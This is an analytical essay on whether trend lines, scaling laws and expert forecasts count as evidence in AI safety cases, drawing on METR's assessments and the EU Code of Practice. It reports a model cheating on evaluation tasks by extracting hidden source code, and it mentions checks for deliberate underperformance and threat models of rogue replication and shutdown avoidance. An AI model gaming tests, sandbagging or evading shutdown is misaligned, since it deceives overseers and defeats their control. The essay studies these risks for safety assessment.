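# Whether Forecasts and Model Projections Count as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

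## Safety cases, evidence and projection models

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out their reasons and evidence for believing that it is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and aviation, railways, offshore oil and defence have since followed. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting it to the most capable AI models, for which evidence is harder to obtain. Developers can test what a model does today, but a safety claim usually also covers what the model will do after a year of use by millions of people, or disasters so rare that nobody expects to see one. To support such claims, developers use trend lines, simulations, risk estimates and expert forecasts. Regulators then have to decide whether these forecasts are themselves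 evidence of safety, or whether only the measurements behind them are.

Before safety cases, regulators mostly wrote detailed rules and operators showed that they had followed them. After the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988, new standards made operators responsible for arguing that their systems were safe. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes this shift and how operators often filed hundreds of pages of analysis without explaining how it related to safety.

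*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a founding text on safety cases for AI. It describes a process in which the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release an AI model. Someone else reviews it, ideally an independent party such as an outside auditor. A board of directors or a regulator then decides, and sometimes the regulator is also the reviewer.

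Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the AI model, who can use it and how, and how long the case holds. The objectives define "safe enough", which in their illustrative sketch means a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, establish it. The evidence, such as test reports, the findings of outside testers and records of expert consultation, supports the smallest claims.

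The sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that an AI model is safe because it lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had set out the steps earlier that year. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists ways in which the AI model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that an AI model that fails them could not carry out those plans. Testers train the AI model on the tasks to draw out its full ability, and confirm that it still fails. The developer must also show that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be, and that the AI model will keep failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) worked out the argument for hacking, down to claims as narrow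 as whether an AI model beat an apprentice's score on one set of vulnerability-finding tasks.

Testers can check some of those steps before release, but not the claim about the rest of the deployment. Better prompts, further training and new software around an AI model (scaffolding) can all make it more capable, and nobody can observe those gains in advance. For scaffolding, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer either argue that the gains will be too small to matter, which is a forecast, or track them and reassess.

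Buhl and colleagues expected the first AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments until AI models crossed dangerous capability thresholds, the levels at which further safeguards become necessary. The forecasting problem would remain after that. Clymer and colleagues also describe a trustworthiness argument, for AI models that could do serious harm but reliably behave well. One step in that argument is the claim that the good behaviour will continue for the whole deployment.

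### Projection models

A projection model is any explicit procedure that turns data and assumptions into a statement about something not yet observed. Its inputs are measurements, expert judgements and parameter values. Its structure is the assumed relation between inputs and output, such as a curve or a causal chain. Its output is a number, a range, a date or a probability. The table gives one hypothetical AI example of each common kind of model.

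| Kind | Inputs | Structure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | An AI model's scores on a hacking test: 15% a year ago, 30% now with better scaffolding | A straight line through time | A score of 45% in a year |
| Scaling law | The errors that small AI models make in predicting text, and the computation that went into training each | A power law: each tenfold rise in computation cuts the error by the same proportion | The error of a much larger AI model that nobody has trained yet |
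| Simulation | How often users attempt misuse, and how often monitors catch them | A program that plays out a month of use thousands of times | The share of runs in which an attempt succeeds |
| Risk model | The number of would-be attackers, the chance that each tries, the chance that AI help makes the difference | A causal chain that multiplies these together | Expected serious attacks per year |
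| Pooled expert forecast | Twenty specialists' separate probabilities that an AI model will cross a capability threshold within a year | A rule for combining them, such as taking the median | One probability |

A trend line's projection can depend heavily on the type of curve chosen. Scores of 15% one year and 30% the next fit a straight line that rises 15 points a year and a curve that doubles every year equally well. The line reaches 45% the following year and the curve reaches 60%. If the developer has set its capability threshold at 50%, the AI model is projected to stay below it under the first assumption and exceed it under the second. Real projections use more data and better methods, which narrow the choice of curve but don't eliminate it.

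People use the word "simulation" both for computer models and for exercises in which staff act out an emergency. Buhl and colleagues class those exercises as empirical tests, which is reasonable because somebody observes what the staff do. A computer simulation of misuse that has not happened, however, is a projection model.

### The definition of evidence and the list of examples

Buhl and colleagues define evidence as "observable facts" that support the claims in the argument. They expect the evidence in AI safety cases to include empirical tests, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgements, and documents that record plans and policies. Their example of a mathematical model is a prediction of the capabilities that an AI model will gain after deployment. Nobody has observed those gains when the developer submits the safety case, so the prediction does not meet a strict reading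 of their definition, even though they list it as evidence.

Their sketch of a complete safety case shows the problem in a more practical form. It lists as evidence an analysis that extrapolates a trend to forecast how later enhancements will affect capabilities. Its assumptions about scope include a buffer: one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus an allowance for extra training. Once the buffer is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The developer presumably uses the trend analysis to decide how large the buffer should be. If so, a single estimate of a year's improvement serves both as evidence for the claim that the AI model will stay below the threshold and as an assumption that only marks the conditions under which the case holds.

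Suppose the improvement expected to take a year takes five months. If the estimate was an assumption, the safety case has expired early and the developer has to start again. If it was evidence, the regulator approved a release based on evidence that turned out to be wrong. Buhl and colleagues meant the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound, so leaving this unclear is hardly a mistake. But a developer using the sketch as a template would need to know whether it was submitting the estimate as an assumption or as evidence.

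The safety case needs the prediction that the AI model will score 45%. The checkable fact is only that a straight line through 15% and 30% reaches 45% a year later, so limiting the definition to that fact would leave out the prediction. *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) drew a related distinction, for safety engineering in general, between source data and the assertions people draw from it.

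Test results need interpreting too. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a model's failure on a set of hacking tasks supports a claim about real hacking only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real ones, and the developer has to state that condition in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming such cases, has a similar step wherever evidence is offered for a claim, in which someone records their judgement that the evidence supports it. But a reviewer can look at a test observation before considering what to infer from it, whereas a projection presented as evidence already contains an inference from known scores to an unknown one.

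Other writers on safety cases have left the same question open. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and describe evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts. Their catalogue of evidence nonetheless includes risk calculations and forecasting, and they list twenty studies as core references for calculated evidence. The practice predates AI safety cases. *SLR Full Extracted Data* (2012), a technical report from Simula Research Laboratory, includes simulation results among its types of safety evidence. Kelly counts fault trees as evidence, and a fault tree is a projection model. Engineers use a diagram of dependencies to combine the failure rates of parts into a probability that the whole system fails. Graydon, a researcher at NASA, pointed out that a writer could replace any item of evidence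 with further argument, and found no clear guidance in theories of argument on when to stop arguing and cite evidence.

Developers have to use calculation to assess some objectives, such as a yearly probability of one in ten million, because nobody can observe a probability that small. Goemans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a qualitative objective. They thought that nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for advanced AI, and that tying test results to one would suggest more rigour than existed.

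### How AI safety cases depart from older practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and the basic idea but left out much of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until they decommission the system. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and justify its release by what testers failed to find. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with the final tests being one step among many.

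They also fault the hacking template for its claim that an AI model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues place evidence directly beneath that claim, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence concerns monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and the developer's ability to respond. It describes what the developer will do if a novel attack appears, but doesn't show that none will.

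Both criticisms matter for projections. Engineers with a record of design decisions can reason from it about how a system will behave later. A developer with only a finished AI model and its test scores has less to reason from and must rely more on the forecast. A forecast that directly supports a claim about next year, with no argument that the curve will hold, has the fault that Feakins and colleagues found in the hacking template. They describe evidence items as "not claims but references to data or results", which leaves open whether a projection is a claim or evidence, because a result can come from a test or from a calculation.

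The contrast with older practice is partly a matter of emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. AI developers could also follow the aerospace example only in part. As Lee and colleagues stress, nobody specifies the capabilities of a large AI model in advance; training produces them and developers discover them afterwards. Better design records would help, but developers would probably still rely on forecasts to some extent.

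### What depends on the answer

Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. How heavy that burden of proof is depends on what counts as evidence. If a forecast counts, a developer who submits one has offered support for its claim about next year, and a sceptical reviewer will be under some pressure to explain what is wrong with the forecast. If only the forecast's inputs count, the developer has supplied some past scores and must still argue that they support the claim. When nobody can tell which projection is right, counting forecasts as evidence will tend to favour release, while counting only their inputs will tend to favour delay.

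What the developer must disclose also changes. Kelly (2011), in a set of lecture slides, notes that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that they need to state and defend the assumptions and implicit judgements in their evidence. A figure of 45% on its own leaves out nearly all of these. For risk calculations, Lee and colleagues ask for transparent assumptions, calibration against real data, and a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes when the parameters are varied. A developer who had to defend the curve as part of its argument would have to disclose more than that, including which other curves it could have used and why it rejected them. Existing laws and company policies only partly settle what developers must disclose.

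Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to judge whether the argument is valid and whether the evidence is relevant and strong, and to verify selected items, for instance by reproducing some of the capability tests. Repeating a test can expose a mistake or a fluke, but recalculating a trend line checks only the arithmetic, and the result will be 45% whatever the AI model later scores. The reviewer also needs to examine the choice of a straight line and how well such lines have predicted scores before. If the projection is classed as evidence, a reviewer may think that reproducing the number is enough.

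Regulators could treat a projection model's outputs as evidence in their own right, and weigh a forecast as they would a test result. They could treat only the model's inputs as evidence, so that its structure is part of the argument and its output is a conclusion the developer must defend. Or they could accept an output as evidence under conditions, chiefly that it is supported by a credibility assessment. This is a documented check that the model is good enough for the developer's specific use.

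## How projections turn test results into safety claims

A developer may have to project in four ways to get from a test result to a safety claim. The first is from the few thousand prompts that testers try to the millions that users will send. The second is from the tools and prompting methods available during testing to the better ones that will follow. The third is from the tested AI model to the next one the developer trains, if the safety claim also covers that model. The fourth is from what an AI model can do to how likely it is to cause harm, which is what the regulator wants to know. Few safety cases need all four projections, but each one requires its own method and rests on an assumption that the developer can't check with the original test.

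### From a test sample to millions of uses

Suppose testers send an AI model 10,000 prompts and it never gives a dangerous answer. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure.

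An upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate allows for 30,000 failures over 100 million uses, although the real number might be zero. Testers would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses. The rule also assumes that graders catch every failure and that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. The second assumption is especially doubtful for misuse, because attackers look for prompts that the testers missed.

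The rule of three uses only the count of passes and failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, got more information out of each prompt by measuring how close it came to causing a failure (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). An AI model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or they can calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the probabilities the model gives each word.

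At large scale, much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues forecast these with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each query's failure probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the share of queries above a given score falls off exponentially at the high end, as it does in a Gumbel distribution. They then plot the logarithm of that share against the score, fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, and extend the line to higher scores.

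As a result, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst query's failure probability by a constant factor. Suppose that factor is one half (an invented figure). If the worst of 100 queries produces a failure once in a million tries (10^−6), the worst of 1,000 should produce one once in a thousand (10^−3), the worst of 10,000 about 3% of the time (10^−1.5) and the worst of 100,000 about 18% of the time (10^−0.75). Testers who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures, but a projection from their data would show a serious problem at 100,000.

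To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They measured how likely each query was to make each of four AI models produce a specific harmful sentence: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the failure probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They then backtested the forecast by comparing it with the real figure, which they had not used to build it.

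The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. But when an AI model answers billions of queries, some events with tiny probabilities will happen.

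Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions with one power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 for questions where no instruction in the test sample had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need the forecast.

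All these experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and none included attackers who adapt to the AI model's refusals. The largest projections covered a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million uses would be a 100,000-fold increase, and the claim that the same straight line holds that far is itself an extrapolation beyond the data. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, and they suggest refitting the line on real usage after release, which would shorten the extrapolation and capture changes in what users ask.

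An attacker can also make the same request many times. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which an AI model succeeds at least once in k attempts. The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict it. If every task has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the model will succeed on about 63% of them within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). If the model always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the others, the average is again 1%, but pass@100 is also only 1%.

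Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how the success probability varies from task to task. They assume it follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of successes on each task then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and they choose the parameters that best fit the observed counts. This method treats a task with no successes in 20 attempts as probably hard, whereas a cruder method might treat it as impossible. They also devote more of their attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because those tasks determine the result when k is large.

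They tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, taken from sets of programming, mathematics and jailbreaking tasks. Using a small fraction of the attempts, they predicted success rates at up to 1,000 attempts per problem more accurately than older methods did. The most common older method, a straight line on logarithmic scales, often predicted success rates above 100%. Another consistently underestimated success rates at high numbers of attempts, which understates the risk when the behaviour is dangerous.

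The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays the same. Kazdan and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't cover adaptive jailbreaking, in which an attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the request. They also couldn't measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and big AI companies would need to predict several orders of magnitude further than the study did. More data wouldn't fully solve this, because the real probabilities may not follow a beta distribution.

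The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, usually a very high one, and needs no such assumption about how failure probabilities vary between queries or tasks. The two newer methods estimate what will probably happen, and a reviewer who accepts the estimate also has to accept the assumed shape of the distribution.

### From today's tools to better ones

Elicitation is the effort that testers make to draw out an AI model's full ability. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much it can matter. In November 2025, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a set of software tasks. With METR's scaffold, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated that length at less than an hour, although it couldn't run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

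METR also gave the AI model up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and found little benefit beyond 5 million. Checks like these can show that testers have got most of what today's tools offer, but not how much next year's tools will add. To estimate that, a developer has to look at how quickly scores have risen as tools improved and assume a rate for the future.

A hypothetical AI model scores 30% on a suite of dangerous tasks, and the capability threshold is 50%. The developer wants to claim that the model will stay below the threshold for a year. A straight-line projection of the score would eventually exceed 100%, so the developer projects the log-odds of success instead. A score of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and the natural logarithm of 3/7 is about −0.85. A score of 50% corresponds to even odds, so its log-odds are zero.

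The test result is 30%, or odds of 3:7. If better tools add 0.7 to the log-odds each year, the odds roughly double to 6:7, and the score in twelve months is about 46%. If they add 1.2, the odds more than triple to about 10:7, and the score is about 59%. Both projections start from the same test result, but the first supports a claim that the AI model will stay under the threshold for the year, and the second supports the opposite claim.

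| Assumed rise in log-odds per year | Score in 12 months | Time until the score reaches 50% | Highest score today that stays below 50% for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46% | 14.5 months | 33% |
| 0.89 | 51% | 11.5 months | 29% |
| 1.2 | 59% | 8.5 months | 23% |

The middle row uses the rate implied by the earlier trend-line example, in which the score rose from 15% to 30% in a year. The straight line in that example stayed under the threshold, but the log-odds curve just crosses it, so a developer has some room to choose the curve that favors its safety case.

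The last column converts the projection into a limit on today's score. A developer who can't rule out the fastest rate could agree to release the AI model only if it scores below 23%. The 27-point gap deliberately left between that limit and the threshold would be a safety margin. At the slowest rate, a 17-point margin would be enough, so the limit would be 33%. The AI model in the example scores 30%, which meets the 33% limit but not the 23% limit.

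The test score is uncertain, as well as the rate. If the suite has 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 30% runs from roughly 21% to 39%. If the true score is 39%, even the slower rate would bring the AI model to 56% within a year. A developer could reduce this error by adding tasks, but a better estimate of the rate requires a different experiment, such as retesting an older AI model with each new generation of tools, so that any change in the score comes from the tools alone. The projection would still assume that tools will keep improving at the same pace and that they help a new AI model as much as the old one.

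### From tested AI models to larger or later ones

Some safety claims also have to cover AI models that don't exist yet, for instance when a company is deciding whether to begin a large training run. A scaling law can forecast a future model's error in predicting text, but the developer then needs a second relation to estimate a dangerous ability, such as hacking, from that error. Alternatively, the developer can measure the ability itself in successive AI models and extend the trend.

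METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. METR has AI models attempt about 170 tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

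The projected horizon depends on the assumed growth rate. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. After METR revised its set of tasks in 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that it grew by a factor of ten a year. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025. After a year of growth, the projected horizon would be about 7.5 hours at the slower rate and about 23 hours at the faster one.

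Better measurements would help to choose between these rates, but measurement has become harder. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so METR had few failures to use in estimating its limit. METR's 95% interval for that limit runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell from these data whether progress sped up in early 2026 or the apparent jump was a statistical accident.

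Stronger evidence of a change came in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

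METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called that figure very uncertain. If the figure is roughly right, a projection based on computation would have missed the acceleration, and a trend line over time assumes a steady rate when the AI models are themselves raising it. A developer could add this feedback to a projection model, but would have to estimate its strength from about a year of data.

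### From capability to probability of harm

An analyst needs a risk model to turn a score on a hacking test into an estimate of how many attacks a regulator should expect. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, each risk model has an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker up.

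Developers using the template first identify the risk models that demand the least sophisticated abilities. If an AI model can't help with the easiest attacks, Goemans and colleagues argue, it probably can't help with harder ones. The proxy tasks are hacking puzzles, and developers need expert opinion or experiments to show how well the puzzles predict real skill. Developers may run the puzzles automatically, with some human oversight, or as trials in which people attempt them with the AI model's help. If no set-up lets a non-expert perform like an apprentice, the developer can claim that the AI model doesn't enable the attack being tested.

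Goemans and colleagues stop at that qualitative claim. To estimate expected harm, an analyst has to multiply several estimates together. In an invented example, 2,000 people have the motive to attack, 5% of them try in a given year, and 1% of attempts succeed without AI, which gives one successful attack a year. If the AI model doubles the chance of success, there will be two. If each successful attack causes an average of £20 million in damage, the AI model adds £20 million a year in expected harm.

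Tests of the AI model provide evidence about only one of these numbers, the doubling. The share of people who try might come from crime records or expert opinion, and it could easily be wrong. The AI model adds one attack every five years if the true share is 1%, and two a year if it is 10%. The same test result therefore gives expected harm of £4 million or £40 million, depending on the share.

Even the doubling is difficult to measure. It is an example of uplift, the ability people gain from the AI model beyond what they could do with other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the uplift ratio as the performance of people using the AI model divided by the performance of people with only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the AI model adds nothing. Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials, which can take months to plan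 and run, but companies release new AI models much more often than that.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would collect AI models already tested in human trials and fit a regression of the form U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + …, where U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is the change in U associated with one more point on that benchmark. For biological risk, the benchmarks might include a graduate-level biology exam. If ten more points on the exam were associated with a 0.2 increase in the uplift ratio, and an earlier AI model had a ratio of 1.5, the forecast for a new one scoring 15 points higher would be 1.8. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast exceeded a set limit.

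Vaccaro and colleagues propose this regression but do not fit it. Their survey of past trials suggests that fitting it now would be difficult. Only five of the nine evaluations they list report a ratio, and those five give nine ratios in total, for tasks ranging from planning a biological attack to reconstructing a virus. With so few points, a regression on several benchmarks could match the data almost perfectly and still predict badly.

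The ratios are also noisy. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. In its next such report, it measured an uplift of 1.5 for the same AI model on that kind of task, which was not significantly different from 1 statistically. A regression can't forecast uplift more accurately than the trials measure it unless it includes enough trials to average out the noise.

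The most serious cases are also hard to forecast. If people can't do a task at all without the AI model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat this as a warning sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But the regression can't include infinite values, so a forecast built on the remaining cases would have no data on the change that matters most.

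For ethical reasons, the trials use safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that uplift on a stand-in predicts uplift on similar tasks, and suggest as one standard that the first should explain more than a quarter of the variation in the second. Elsewhere they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is much weaker because it means explaining only about 6% of the variation. The trials also mostly score the quality of a plan or an answer, so someone who puts a ratio of 2 into the multiplication above is assuming that plans with twice the score succeed twice as often.

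### METR's trend-based safety arguments

METR combined several of these steps in its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether AI models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months could make a catastrophe possible, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or through "rogue replication". In rogue replication, a model acquires the resources to run independently of people and avoids shutdown.

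METR started from the measured time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes, which it judged to be in line with past growth. It then resampled its data many times, each time calculating a growth rate for OpenAI's AI models and a starting point for the projection. It set the starting date 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using a similar AI model internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, so that only one in forty would be higher, and got a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.

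To leave some margin, METR then set an upper bound of 20 hours, which it thought most reasonable ways of extending the trend would stay below. It argued that the danger would be low even at that level, because AI models would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, and the horizon for 80% reliability would probably be about a quarter as long. METR also had evidence that AI models do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Some models that could complete hour-long programming tasks had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and METR's study of experienced developers in early 2025 had found little or no gain in productivity from AI.

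For the first route, METR also argued that researchers working ten times as fast could spend only a tenth of their former time on each job. Reading and correcting AI-written code probably takes longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation. Rogue replication would need an AI model to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR concluded that the risk of AI takeover from on-trend AI models over the six months was very low.

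METR quantified only one of the margin's two parts. The projected 13 hours and 25 minutes is about six and a half hours below the 20-hour bound. METR says that 20 hours is in turn below the level needed for catastrophe, but not what that level is. A reviewer who wanted to know how wrong the trend could be before the conclusion failed would therefore have to estimate the gap between 20 hours and that level from METR's qualitative reasons.

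The conclusion also depended on several conditions, which METR stated openly:

| Condition | What METR relied on |
|---|---|
| Growth stays on trend, with no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation | Several years of past data; METR did not estimate the chance of a break |
| The tests drew out the AI model's full ability | METR's own checks, and OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
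| The AI model did not deliberately underperform | A review of 81 transcripts, and OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the AI model to hide its reasoning |
| The 20-hour bound is reasonable | Confidential information from OpenAI |

METR took OpenAI's assurances as true without verifying them. It also pointed out that it had been making projections of this kind for only about eight months. They covered OpenAI alone, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*

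METR had worded the first condition differently in its report on GPT-5 three months earlier. It found then that "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined incremental as no bigger an improvement than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because a forecast needs to predict the amount of improvement. METR acknowledged the circularity and said that in future it would use inputs such as calendar time or computation to define the period covered. The newer claim, about six months of development without a breakthrough, is easier to check afterwards, though people could still disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

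METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not accept Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used the AI model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and judged that the survey was little guide to the overall risk. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the AI model had automated any major field. It advised Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

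The June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the trend in a different way. METR (2026) found that the model cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was above 270 hours. When it excluded the attempts with cheating, the time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. In the 2025 assessment, the choice of how to count cheating had moved the estimate only from about 2 hours and 45 minutes to 3 hours and 48 minutes.

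METR did not consider any of the new figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had measured a model in 2025 and used the trend to project what would come next, but in 2026 it used the trend to help estimate the ability of a model it had already tested. A model that had broken from the trend would be the hardest to recognise this way, so the case depended heavily on OpenAI's benchmark scores being sound.

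## What AI rules and company frameworks ask for

METR itself chose the question, the six-month period and the 20-hour bound for its assessment of OpenAI's models. Companies that follow the European Union's official code of practice have to make projections of this kind and explain them to a regulator. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet those duties.

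A company that signs the voluntary Code writes two kinds of document. Its Framework describes how it assesses and manages risk across all its AI models. A Model Report explains why the risks from a particular model are acceptable, so it is close to a safety case. The company must normally give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model.

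### Timelines and pooled forecasts in the EU Code

Companies that follow the Code divide each major risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds and are defined mainly by what an AI model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need on reaching each tier. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Measure 1.1 allows the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and requires the company to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

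The hypothetical AI model scores 30% on a suite of dangerous tasks, and the threshold is 50%. If the company thinks better tools will add between 0.7 and 1.2 to the model's log-odds each year, it could report that the model will reach the threshold in 8.5 to 14.5 months. It would also have to explain where the two rates came from, and probably why it projected log-odds instead of raw scores. Even 8.5 months might be too late an estimate, because the calculation covers only the present model and the Code also covers any that the company expects to have.

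A company may base its estimate partly on forecasts and surveys "produced with other providers". Pooling makes sense for quantities that no single company controls, such as how fast outside developers improve scaffolding. It averages out one company's odd assumptions, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make. For example, companies that each fitted a trend to scores from 2023 to 2025 would all have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025. A company that adopts a pooled figure must still justify it, which could be difficult if its competitors did not share their data.

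After release, companies must make their best efforts to gather information relevant to these timelines. At least once a year, they must also check whether their Framework suits how they expect to develop AI models over the next 12 months. Both steps should improve the next forecast, but neither requires a company to tell the AI Office how the dates it forecast compared with what happened.

### From a forecast to a release decision

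A company may also use forecasts earlier, when it gathers what the Code calls "model-independent information" about a risk. Measure 3.1 lists several ways to do this, including literature reviews, expert panels, databases of past incidents, and forecasts of general trends such as those in computation and algorithmic efficiency. These are examples, so a company could leave forecasting out. The Code gives a forecast the same label as a record of a past incident, even though the forecast is an inference about the future.

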